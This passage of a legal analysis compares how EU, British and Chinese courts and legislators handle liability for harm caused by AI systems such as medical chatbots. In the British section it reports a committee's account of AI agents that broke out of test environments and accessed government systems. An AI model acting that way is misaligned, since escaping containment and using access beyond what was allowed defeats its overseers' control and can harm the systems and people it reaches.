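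The presumption about safety rules helps claimants only if those rules are in force. The EU has postponed many duties for high-risk AI under its AI Act to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some AI built into regulated products, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). The official reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Until the duties apply, some claimants will have fewer breaches to point to, even though the liability rules haven't changed.

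### Defects that nobody could have discovered

The new directive keeps the development-risk defence. The company bears the burden of proof, and it cannot rely on its own ignorance because the test uses the most advanced knowledge accessible.

For ordinary goods, the period that matters usually ends when the maker puts them on the market. If the maker keeps control, for example because it can send updates, the period lasts as long as that control does. So if researchers discover in March that a chatbot run on a company's own servers gives dangerous advice about blood clots, the company can't defend an answer from June by showing that nobody knew in January. It might still argue that nobody could have discovered a particular failure. But it is well known that chatbots make things up, and a court could treat the missing safeguard, rather than the particular wrong answer, as the defect.

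The defence has also done little for companies so far. Wagner knows of no German case in 40 years in which it succeeded, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice does not allow it for manufacturing defects. AI could make it more useful, but the lack of successful cases suggests that judges read it narrowly.

Member states can remove the defence, and Finland has long done so. Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed. Germany has kept it except for genetically engineered products, and the government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), left AI companies free to use it. A state that wants to remove the defence now may do so only for specific categories of products, must justify the change in the public interest, and must notify the Commission and then wait up to six months. A parliament could probably remove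 it for some kinds of AI this way, but a judge can't, however dangerous the system.

### Which states are ready

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith surveyed all 27 in late summer. The table adds what Januschewsky reported about Germany and Austria on 4 December. Other states may also have made progress during the autumn, since Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws then.

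| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria's justice ministry finished consulting on its draft in November, but the government had not sent parliament a bill.

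A directive can't impose duties on a private company until a state has put it into law. If a state misses the deadline, its judges have more work, because they must read the old statute in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. A Spanish judge might therefore have to decide whether "product" in an older law can include software. A claimant who loses because the state was late may be able to sue the state.

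Member states that transpose the directive on time may still adopt different rules. The directive forbids stricter or more lenient national rules unless it provides otherwise, but Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties". Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims that depend on fault. Nannini (2025) explains in *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* that it would have covered harms outside product liability, such as discrimination and privacy violations. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a developer had broken certain AI Act duties, courts could have presumed that its fault caused the system's output. The victim would still have had to prove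 the damage.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal because it expected no agreement. Competitiveness had become a priority by then. In September 2024 Mario Draghi's report on Europe's economy had argued that regulation was holding back technology companies. The withdrawal coincided with an AI summit in Paris, where the Commission's Henna Virkkunen promised to cut red tape and the American vice president, JD Vance, attacked further regulation. Axel Voss, who was steering the proposal through the European Parliament, said that the withdrawal would benefit only the largest technology companies.

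But the official reason was at least partly true. By October 2024 France was arguing that the proposal might do more harm than good, and Belgium, Austria and the Czech Republic had doubts too. Several states had no comparable procedure for disclosing evidence, and the Czechs pointed out that nobody had produced cases showing a need for the law. Concerns about competitiveness probably made the stalled proposal easier to drop.

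Nannini argues that the Commission's withdrawal of the proposal will hurt innovation by leaving companies to deal with 27 sets of national rules. This is plausible for a start-up selling across Europe, but the proposal set only a minimum standard, so states could have kept stricter rules and some differences would have remained. Wagner thinks the Commission was right to withdraw it because ordinary fault law is better suited to weighing free speech against personal rights.

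The two decisions could combine badly for an injured patient. If Wagner is right that a chatbot's advice is information, the patient must prove carelessness under national law, and the proposal that would have made this easier to prove is gone. Legislators made both choices, so the developer can benefit without any judge mentioning innovation.

### Business freedom in the Court of Justice

The Court of Justice sometimes weighs a company's interests openly. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a company can rely on its own right instead of appealing to industrial policy.

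In *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), a Belgian music rights society wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for illegal file-sharing. A Brussels court had ordered the provider to stop the infringements, and the case reached the Court of Justice on appeal. The Court ruled out an order to filter. It weighed the society's copyright against the provider's freedom to do business, and found that requiring a complicated, costly and permanent system at the provider's own expense would seriously infringe that freedom. It also counted customers' privacy and their freedom to receive information against the order.

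This is close to innovation reasoning, but the Court protected one company from a disproportionate burden and did not rely on the growth of the internet. Legislators had already forbidden general duties to monitor traffic. The case concerned an order to prevent future copying, so a company that has already injured someone can make little use of it.

*Google France* (2010) shows how judges can add detail to a statute. Trade mark owners, including Louis Vuitton, objected that searches for their names brought up advertisements for imitations. The EU's E-Commerce Directive gave hosts a safe harbour from liability. The Court held that Google could use it only if its role was neutral, that is, technical, automatic and passive, without knowledge or control of what it stored. Google could charge for advertisements and still qualify, but helping to write them might disqualify it. The Court left the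 French courts to apply this test. An AI developer would struggle to pass it because its system writes the text.

In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, the Court ruled against a Romanian online marketplace. Someone had placed an advertisement there that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, thought the safe harbour could protect the marketplace. The judges disagreed and held that the marketplace was responsible under EU data protection law for the personal data in its advertisements, and couldn't use the safe harbour to escape its duties under that law. It had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and check that the person shown had placed them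 or consented.

Under the SPC's notice rule, prompt removal would probably have protected the marketplace, and in the United States Section 230 would probably have barred the claim. The adviser and the judges reached opposite conclusions from the same statutes, so the legislators hadn't settled the question. The judges' choice went against an industry that had relied on the safe harbour for 25 years.

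### Copyright and AI

EU legislators also weighed innovation in copyright law. In 2019 they allowed companies to copy works for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer) if the companies have lawful access to the works and the owner hasn't reserved the right in a suitable way. One stated aim was to encourage innovation in the private sector. Research organisations received a broader exception that owners can't opt out of.

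The photographer Robert Kneschke sued the German non-profit LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building a dataset of almost six billion links to images with descriptions. The Hamburg regional court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception. Hamburg's higher regional court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025 and held that the general exception applied too. The website's terms had prohibited automated copying, but the court found that he hadn't shown that a machine could read that prohibition in 2021. It allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

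The Munich regional court ruled against OpenAI in November 2025, in a decision the company could appeal. The music rights society GEMA had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs. The judges held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, and that the text and data mining exception covers copying for analysis but not the storage of whole texts in a model. They rejected an interpretation of the exception friendlier to technology and innovation because they found its wording clear.

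The two rulings are compatible because LAION copied a picture to check it against its description, while OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics. The Munich judges' refusal is good evidence that European judges leave the balance to legislators, but it comes from a single trial court, and another court could read the same words more generously.

In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian court referred questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, after a news publisher complained that Google's chatbot had summarised one of its articles. The court asked whether training and the chatbot's answers involve copying or publishing protected work, whether the text and data mining exception covers training, and whether Google is responsible for what a user's prompt produces. The Court of Justice's answers would also bind German courts.

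### What a judge can still do

In an injury case, a judge has the most freedom in applying the definition of a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One judge could decide that people know chatbots make mistakes and so can't expect a doctor's accuracy. Another could decide that if a company invites people to describe their symptoms, its chatbot must at least recognise an emergency. The first judge wouldn't need to mention innovation to set the lower standard.

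Under the directive, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice that answers may be wrong wouldn't protect the developer the way a similar notice helped protect the one in Liang's case. Foreseeable misuse doesn't excuse the maker either, although a court may reduce the damages if the patient was careless about his own health.

In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, a report for a German technology site, Nicolas (2026) expects that courts will have to work out when software errors justify a claim. Their answers will be easier to study than American settlements, because member states must publish final judgments from their appeal and highest courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. This duty doesn't cover settlements or trial judgments that nobody appeals.

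## How British courts treat innovation when they develop the common law

The EU's new directive does not apply in Great Britain, so someone injured by a chatbot there would have to rely mainly on negligence. In principle, judges could develop that law to favour a young industry, but the way they develop the common law makes this difficult.

### Extending the law by analogy

In 2008, police officers in Huddersfield struggled with a suspected drug dealer on a busy street and knocked over a frail 76-year-old woman. When she sued, the police relied on earlier cases in which judges had worried that liability would distract officers from fighting crime. Defendants who appeal to innovation make the same kind of argument, that a court should spare a useful activity from liability for the public's sake.

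In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled for a pedestrian whom police officers had carelessly knocked over. Lord Reed explained that judges do not decide afresh in every case whether a duty of care would be fair. If earlier cases recognise a duty in that kind of situation, the judge applies it. If they don't settle the matter, the judge looks for the closest decided cases, weighs the reasons for and against a duty, and decides whether to extend the law by a small step. Anyone who carelessly knocks over a pedestrian is liable, so the police needed a special exemption, and the Court found no basis for one.

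This means a claimant who wants the court to recognise a new duty has to find a similar case, and a company that already owes a duty can't escape it by pointing to the growth of its industry. Policy arguments matter mostly when the situation is new.

It is debatable whether a chatbot's bad advice is a new situation. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, also from 2018, a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait up to four or five hours in an emergency department. A nurse would have seen him within about half an hour. He went home, and bleeding in his skull left him permanently disabled. The Supreme Court held the hospital trust liable and saw no need to weigh policy, because hospitals already owed their patients a duty of care. The patient with the blood clot would compare the chatbot to that receptionist. Its developer would reply that the hospital had accepted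 Darnley as a patient, and that a chatbot is more like a medical encyclopedia.

### Desirable activities

Section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006, which applies in England and Wales, lets judges consider an activity's value at a later step, when they decide how careful the defendant should have been. They may ask whether requiring a precaution might prevent a "desirable activity" or discourage people from helping to run it.

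The government presented this as a restatement of existing law. In 2003 the House of Lords, then the highest court, had rejected a claim by a young man who broke his neck diving into a shallow lake in a Cheshire park. The council could have closed the beaches, but the judges considered what other visitors would have lost.

Judges have seldom cited section 1 since, and it is hard to find a case in which it changed the outcome. In *Hopps v Mott MacDonald* (2009), a roadside bomb in Iraq injured an engineer, who argued that he should have had an armoured vehicle. The judge considered the value of rebuilding Iraq and ruled against him. The next year the Court of Appeal upheld damages for a boy hurt in a Scouts' game played in the dark. The dissenting judge relied on the principle in section 1, which he thought had always been part of the common law.

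An AI company could argue that health chatbots are a desirable activity, especially where people wait weeks to see a doctor. But the court would have to consider the particular precaution. Sending users with dangerous symptoms to an emergency line would not stop anyone from running a chatbot, while having a doctor check every answer probably would. The section doesn't help a company that faces strict liability.

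### English law as an attraction

Senior judges talk about technology more freely outside the courtroom. Sir Geoffrey Vos chaired the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, lawyers and academics, when it published a statement on cryptoassets in 2019. He said he hoped the statement would give the market confidence. In 2025, as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, he launched a similar project on harm from AI. He called the project "an example of English law jurisdictional leadership", according to Henderson Chambers' *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026).

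Vos wants companies to know what they will have to pay for, whereas Xiao Wan, the Hangzhou judge, was worried about the cost itself. But certainty also has a commercial purpose. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* notes the suggestion that the project could bring more AI contracts and disputes to England and Wales. Businesses choose which law governs their contracts and accident victims usually don't, so a country competing for contracts has some reason to please businesses.

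Not every senior judge thinks courts should lead. In a 2019 lecture, *The Potential and Perils of Financial Technology*, the Supreme Court judge Lord Hodge said that judges lacked the institutional competence to create a suitable legal regime for fintech. Creating one would take consultation and policy-making, which a court can't do while resolving a single dispute.

### The taskforce's statement on AI

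*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), published in July 2026 after a public consultation, covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. It defines AI as autonomous technology. Six barristers drafted the statement after consulting a wider group of academics and lawyers. Matthew Lavy, who chaired the drafting, said that victims of AI did not need a new liability regime.

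The statement is not law, but courts may well follow it. A High Court judge adopted the taskforce's analysis of cryptoassets within weeks of its publication in 2019. Mishcon de Reya expects the new statement to be persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

The drafters expect contracts to settle most disputes between businesses and negligence to cover most of the rest. They see "no conceptual reason" why negligence can't apply to AI failures. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* sets out how they apply it along the supply chain:

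| Defendant | When the drafters expect liability |
|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Unlikely for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested |
| Developer of a specific application, such as a scan reader | Possible if it should have known that harmful errors were likely and hard for users to notice |
| Professional who uses AI | If careless in choosing, checking or relying on it, and sometimes in not using it |
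| Business whose chatbot speaks for it | Possible for careless false statements |

The drafters doubt that the maker of a general-purpose model could foresee each particular use, because people can do so many things with it. This protects a company that only supplies a model to other firms, but gives less protection to one that also runs the chatbot. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their symptoms, so it could hardly call the patient's question unforeseeable. The patient might still have trouble, because the drafters also conclude that a developer doesn't normally "make" the statements its chatbot generates. He would do better to claim that the company designed or tested the system carelessly.

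According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the drafters think a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Unpredictability helped the developer in Hangzhou, but it is a weaker argument under the English test, which requires only that the kind of act was foreseeable. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* described AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. After such incidents, a developer would struggle to argue that similar ones were unforeseeable. But the drafters admit that courts may need to develop the law before they can impose liability for the most autonomous systems.

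### Misuse by strangers

The drafters think a developer is unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses its AI. They compare the developer with a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will commit crimes. They allow exceptions if the system was obviously dangerous, or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable.

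A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with a knife manufacturer, and seems right to, because misuse of an AI model can do far more widespread damage than misuse of a knife. A manufacturer also loses control of a knife once it sells it, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user. A company that releases its model for anyone to download gives up that power, so the second exception might be easier to apply to the more cautious developer that doesn't release its model. A claimant could try to avoid this result by arguing that the release itself was careless.

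English judges have let unusual claims of this sort go forward. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the widow of a man who died while breaking up a ship in Bangladesh sued a British company involved in the ship's sale. The Court of Appeal found it arguable that the company owed the man a duty because it had created a source of danger, but did not decide whether she should win. An AI developer's lawyers would stress that the shipyard's dangers were well known and specific, and that courts are reluctant to recognise duties to an unlimited class of people.

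### Professionals and hospitals

Doctors, lawyers and other professionals are judged by what a competent member of their profession would have done. The drafters expect a professional to check that an AI system suits the task, to understand it well enough and to review its output. They also think a radiologist could be negligent for not using a system that would have found a cancer. Ignoring a tool may become harder to justify as it becomes more common, so negligence law can encourage professionals to adopt a technology.

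Some organisations also owe duties that they can't hand over to anyone else. If an NHS trust uses an outside company's diagnostic tool and a fault in it injures a patient, the drafters think the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step. The trust could then ask the developer to contribute to the damages. It is less clear whether the patient would have to show that somebody was careless. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) explains that this kind of duty usually makes an organisation liable for its contractor's negligence. If a court required negligence, the patient would still have to prove that the developer was careless, although he would not have to sue it.

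### When nobody can explain the output

If nobody can reconstruct why a model gave an answer, a claimant may be unable to show that more care would have prevented the harm. The drafters think courts could treat the claimant's evidence generously where the defendant failed to keep records, and that experts could test the system with different inputs or safeguards. Such tests would help the patient if the model usually advised going to hospital when his conversation was rerun with an emergency warning in place.

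They also point to two exceptions to the usual proof of causation:

- In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), workers developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and science couldn't identify which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk.
- If several careless parties contribute to one injury, a claimant may need to show only that each made a material contribution. The drafters imagine two waste plants, one run by AI, that together pollute a river beyond a certain threshold.

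Courts have confined the *Fairchild* exception to personal injury, so the patient could at least ask a court to apply it. He would struggle, though, because *Fairchild* dealt with gaps in medical science rather than in a company's records. His own conduct could also reduce his damages, but not to zero on that ground alone.

### Objections to the statement

The drafters suggest that a company that updates its software to fix dangers may be more likely to owe users a duty. A&O Shearman sees a risk that developers will stop issuing updates, but thinks they have a stronger incentive to continue, because a company that leaves a known danger unfixed is more likely to injure someone and to look careless afterwards.

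Others complain about what the statement leaves out. In its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), which speaks for claimants' lawyers, asked the drafters to say more about injuries. The final version added material on hospitals and multiple causes. Goldsmith, a Law Gazette columnist, praised the advice but called the statement "context-free" because it omits the wider dangers that AI's critics are protesting about.

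The most serious objection is about who ends up paying. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) complained that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that use their systems. Suppose a small company builds a triage app on another company's model, and the contract caps the developer's liability to it at £100,000. If a flaw in the model injures a patient and the damages are £2 million, the small company may owe the full amount and recover only £100,000 from the developer. If the small company goes bankrupt, the patient has to sue the developer, which the drafters think will often owe him nothing.

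Lavy and colleagues set out to explain existing law, so this is mainly a criticism of that law, and it counts against the view that existing law is good enough. The business committee also listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety.

### What judges did in two AI cases

Two intellectual property rulings can be compared with the judges' speeches. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency sued the London company behind Stable Diffusion. During the 2025 trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" of its photographs into the country by offering the model there.

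Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument in November 2025. She accepted that something intangible could be an "article" under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, but found that the model had never stored or reproduced the photographs. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over imitations of its watermarks in some generated images. The judge acknowledged that the balance between AI companies and the creative industries mattered greatly to society, but said she could decide only the issues left in the case. In December she allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Her interpretation of the statute benefits the AI industry by letting a company train a model abroad and offer it in Britain.

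The other case concerned a patent. Emotional Perception AI had designed a neural network that recommends music by learning which tracks people would find similar. British law doesn't allow patents for computer programs "as such", and the Patent Office refused the application. The company won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in its favour, abandoning a test that British courts had used for almost 20 years.

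The Court held that a neural network is a computer program, but that an invention which uses hardware is not merely a program. It sent the application back to the Patent Office to decide whether the invention was new and inventive enough. The ruling makes it easier for AI companies to show that their inventions are more than programs, which is the first test for a patent. The Court's main reason was that Britain and the European Patent Office apply the same treaty and should interpret it in the same way. The judgment does not show whether the judges wanted to help the AI industry.

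### Where Parliament chose the rule

Parliament dealt with self-driving cars before the courts had to. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. If the owner knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer can refuse to pay the owner, but an injured pedestrian can still claim.

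Ministers wanted Britain to lead in driverless cars, and chose a rule that gets victims compensated quickly. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and requires such cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. There is no similar scheme for chatbots. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car could claim from the car's insurer. If he were instead hit by a driver who had fainted after taking a chatbot's advice, he would first have to persuade a judge that the chatbot's developer owed him a duty.

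Software also remains largely outside strict liability. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods and electricity, and the taskforce's drafters think the Act will generally apply to AI only when it is part of a physical product. Clyde & Co explains that the Act may cover a smart fridge but probably not a stand-alone AI system, which doesn't count as electricity just because its output travels as electrical signals.

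The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms to Parliament, is reviewing the Act. According to Wiggin's *Product liability*, the Commission has spoken of the need to "correct the balance between protecting people from harm and supporting industry". APIL thinks the law currently favours business too much.

In October 2026 the Law Commission's *Product liability* project provisionally proposed treating software and AI systems as products, even when companies supply them only online. In cases with exceptional problems of evidence, courts could presume a defect unless the producer proved otherwise. The proposals are close to the EU's new rules, though the Commission would keep the existing defences, including the development-risk defence, and update them for digital products.

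The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. Parliament would then have to pass a law. New liability rules rarely apply to products that companies have already supplied, so someone injured by a chatbot in 2027 would almost certainly have to prove negligence.

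## Internet courts, how they work and what studies of them have found

China's three internet courts hear little except online disputes, whereas British judges decide technology disputes alongside road accident and family cases. The internet courts also deal with the same companies repeatedly, so they are an obvious place to look for judges who favour an industry. Researchers have looked for signs of such bias in win rates, damages and companies' innovation. Most cases about deaths and serious injuries caused by AI, however, would now go to other courts.

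### Courts next door to the companies

The Supreme People's Court (SPC) opened the first internet court in Hangzhou on 18 August 2017. Hangzhou is the home of Alibaba, whose shopping sites Taobao and Tmall were already producing huge numbers of lawsuits there. According to China Justice Observer's *China Establishes Three Internet Courts to Try Internet-Related Cases Online* (2018), the SPC wanted to use the Hangzhou court to work out rules for online litigation. The SPC opened two more in September 2018, one in Beijing, where Baidu and JD have their headquarters, and one in Guangzhou, the capital of Tencent's home province.

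Officials also gave the courts a political purpose. Zhou (2018) reports in *Judicial Interpretations of Provisions of the Supreme People's Court on Several Issues* that Du Qian, the Hangzhou court's president, connected the court with a national strategy of using the internet to make China stronger.

In 2018 a firm called Gongdao supported the Hangzhou court's systems, with technical help from Alibaba and money from a company the city government controlled. Alibaba's businesses were involved in most of the city's online disputes, and China Justice Observer reported public doubts about whether the court could stay independent.

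### Trials at home

Litigants can do everything from filing a claim to paying the fees on a computer or phone. The Hangzhou court's evidence platform connects to Taobao and Tmall, so a buyer can transfer the order, the delivery record and the chat messages into the case, as China Justice Observer's *How does Hangzhou Internet Court hear cases online and use electronic evidence?* explains. If everyone agrees and the judge approves, the parties don't have to be online at the same time. They then have 24 hours to put questions to each other, 24 hours to finish answering, 48 hours to argue and 24 hours for closing statements.

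Getting evidence directly from a shopping site works well for a dispute over a parcel. A claim that a chatbot caused a death would probably need expert witnesses and the developer's safety tests, which the site can't supply.

In its first year, the Beijing Internet Court's 35 judges closed 25,333 cases, or about 720 each, according to the court's report on that year. Hearings lasted 37 minutes on average, and cases took an average of 40 days. Copyright made up 77.7% of the 34,263 cases the court accepted, while only 173 concerned product liability. *Judges call for joint oversight of AI expansion* (Cao, 2025) reports that the court had concluded more than 245,000 cases by September 2025.

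Internet courts rank with district courts, the lowest of China's four levels. Appeals go to an intermediate court in the same city, unless a specialised court has jurisdiction. In Beijing, intellectual property appeals go to a specialised court, according to China Daily's *Beijing Internet Court handles mountains of casework online*. In the Beijing court's first year, the parties accepted 98.3% of its first-instance rulings without appealing.

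### Where a claim over a death would go

Until late 2025 the internet courts heard most claims that someone had infringed another person's rights online, as well as claims over defective products bought on shopping platforms. On 1 November 2025 the SPC ended both powers, along with the courts' jurisdiction over online copyright and online loans, and gave them disputes over data, personal information and privacy, virtual property and online unfair competition. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction Over AI Copyright* (2025) includes a translation of the new rules. CCTV News reported that the SPC wanted the internet courts to concentrate on new and complex cases and leave traditional online disputes to other courts.

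The table shows which court would probably hear a claim first in the urban districts of Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou. Elsewhere, ordinary courts hear all these claims.

| Claim | Before November 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A family sues a chatbot's developer for carelessly causing a death | Internet court | District court |
| A buyer sues over an injury from a defective device bought on a shopping platform | Internet court | District court |
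| A pedestrian sues after a car using driver assistance hits him | District court | District court |
| A patient sues under his online contract with a chatbot's provider | Internet court | Internet court |
| A patient sues over leaked health records | Internet court | Internet court |
| Prosecutors bring a public interest case over a dangerous online service | Internet court | Internet court |

Very large claims start in an intermediate court or higher, so a case over a disaster that injured many people could bypass the internet courts because of its size alone.

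The patient with the blood clot has the most realistic chance of reaching an internet court through the contract claim. China's Civil Code lets someone injured by a breach of contract choose between suing on the contract and suing for wrongful harm. The patient would have to show that the provider had promised safer advice than it gave, which is difficult if its terms warn that answers may be wrong. A dead user's relatives would have more trouble, because they never made a contract with the provider.

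The SPC can also reverse part of the change by letting a provincial high court assign other specific types of online case to an internet court. If Chinese judges came to regard injuries caused by chatbots as a new and complex kind of dispute, Zhejiang's high court could send those cases to Hangzhou's internet court.

If Liang filed his claim over the wrong campus today, it would probably go to a district court.

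### How model rulings reach other judges

District judges can still learn what the Hangzhou court decided. The SPC runs a national case database and instructs judges to search it for similar rulings and take them into account, although they cannot use such a ruling as the legal basis for a judgment. According to *Eight Years of Judicial Protection from the Cloud* (Wu, 2026), the database includes eight of the Guangzhou Internet Court's cases on data and algorithms.

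These rulings also influenced the SPC's 2026 Opinions on AI disputes. According to People's Court Daily, the drafters reviewed the database's AI cases one by one. For questions that the Opinions leave open, such as copyright in AI-generated work, they plan to publish reference cases and answers to judges' queries before writing a rule. An internet court that decides a question early therefore has a good chance of influencing the national answer.

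But these courts have mostly decided who owns AI-generated content and what users may do with it. In one Guangzhou case, a blogger gave an AI tool about 1,700 characters of false claims about an investment company and told it to expand them into a long article. The court held the blogger responsible because he had supplied the material, given the instructions and published the result. The case is a poor comparison for a patient who typed in his own symptoms, since the patient was asking for correct advice, though a developer might still cite it against him.

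The Guangzhou judges may also help injured people indirectly. In August 2026 the city's courts opened a shared centre where specialists help judges with technical questions, such as how to audit an algorithm. Wu reports that it serves every court in the city, so a district judge could use it when hearing a claim that an AI's answer caused a death.

### Repeat players and repeat referees

Supporters of specialised courts expect their judges to understand the subject better and decide similar cases alike. Critics worry that judges who hear only one kind of dispute adopt the assumptions of the people who appear before them most often.

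The American scholar Marc Galanter gave the best-known account of that advantage in 1974. He distinguished "one-shotters", who go to court once, from "repeat players", such as insurers, who go regularly. A repeat player knows the procedure and keeps good records. It can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one. Unlike a bereaved family, the developer cares about later cases as well as the current one.

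Chinese courts send companies "judicial suggestions", non-binding letters advising them to fix a problem that judges noticed while hearing cases. In *Beyond Repeat Players*, Ma (2025) observed that technology giants comply with the internet courts' suggestions at high rates, and attributes this to long-term cooperation in which both sides share information and expect something in return. Ma calls the courts "repeat referees" and thinks this relationship may help explain why such companies win so often, but warns that it could damage the courts' integrity and credibility.

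This kind of cooperation can protect users. If judges notice that a chatbot mishandles medical questions, a letter from the court could lead the developer to fix it sooner than a lawsuit would. But a developer that follows a court's advice gains evidence that it was careful. Liang lost partly because the developer had displayed warnings and used a standard method of improving accuracy. A judge who had recommended those measures might find it awkward to call them inadequate if a user later died.

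The Beijing court's own reports describe extensive contact with companies. In its first year it brought in mediation committees from 13 internet platforms, including Alibaba and JD, and arranged a settlement of more than 300 disputes involving Sina and Qihoo. More recently it has set up nine judges' workstations, some in areas with many technology firms, according to People's Court Daily. It also hears one lawsuit as a model and uses the result to resolve similar ones. A platform's in-house lawyer praised this practice for saving money. It saves claimants money too, but if the model claimant has a weak case or a poor lawyer, the others may suffer.

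The 2025 change could make these relationships closer. China Daily (2024) reports that internet companies were involved in more than 84% of the Beijing court's recent personal data cases, which are now a core part of its work.

### What a win rate can show

Tencent, based in Shenzhen's Nanshan district, seemed to win so often in the ordinary district court there that Chinese internet users nicknamed it the "Nanshan sure-winner", a pun on the Chinese name for Pizza Hut. Chen (2023) examined that court's judgments in Tencent's cases from 2018 to 2020 and found no conclusive evidence that the company's economic power had captured the court, according to Yang, Jiang and Wang (2026) in *How Courts Act as Institutional Actors in Governance*.

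A 2021 report by the China University of Political Science and Law found that the internet companies it studied won more than 70% of their intellectual property cases, and 80 to 90% of those in which they were the plaintiffs. It compared Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen from 2018 to 2020 and found no advantage for companies based in the city where the court sat (AFD China's *Report Shows Fair Judicial Environment For IP Protection Of Internet Enterprises* (2021)). This is evidence against favouritism towards local companies, but it doesn't show whether judges favour internet companies in general over the individuals who sue them, because a court that favoured all internet companies equally would produce the same pattern.

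High win rates don't prove bias either, because companies in China, as in the United States, can settle the claims they expect to lose. Suppose 100 people complain that a company's product injured them, and 40 of them have good claims. The company settles 35 of the good claims and fights the other 65. A perfectly fair judge would rule for the company in the 60 bad cases and against it in the remaining five, giving it a win rate of about 92%.

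Bias towards a company can even lower its win rate. If people know that a court favours a company, those with doubtful claims won't sue it there. Only the strongest claims reach the judge, who may feel unable to reject all of them. To detect bias, a researcher needs to know how the same kind of case would have ended before a different judge.

### Local favourites

Yang and colleagues analysed 47,641 first-instance trade mark judgments from 2014 to 2021, taken from the public database China Judgments Online. They counted a plaintiff as winning if the court upheld any part of the claim. They then used regression, which estimates the effect of one feature of a case while holding other recorded features constant.

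Plaintiffs from outside the area were more likely to win than local ones but received less money. When the defendant was a corporation, the plaintiff's odds of winning fell by about 64%. Because most of these plaintiffs win, their chance of winning fell by much less than that. A plaintiff with a 95% chance against a small trader would have about an 87% chance against a corporation. Corporations that lost paid about 54% more.

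Yang and colleagues conclude that judges use their discretion to serve local goals while staying within the law, and judges they interviewed described doing so. When big brands sue small shops in bulk, these judges may reduce the damages so that local businesses survive. Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing judges weighing the economic cost to defendants.

The figures alone have a more ordinary explanation. Brands from other provinces often sue small shops over a few counterfeit items, which would justify low damages in any court. A regression can't fully correct for this unless the judgments record how much each shop sold. Trade mark law also gives judges unusual freedom in setting damages, since in 97% of these cases they chose a sum within statutory limits instead of calculating the loss. Chinese courts use set formulas to work out much of the compensation for death and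 injury, so a judge who wanted to spare an AI company would have less room to reduce the award and could more easily find the company not at fault.

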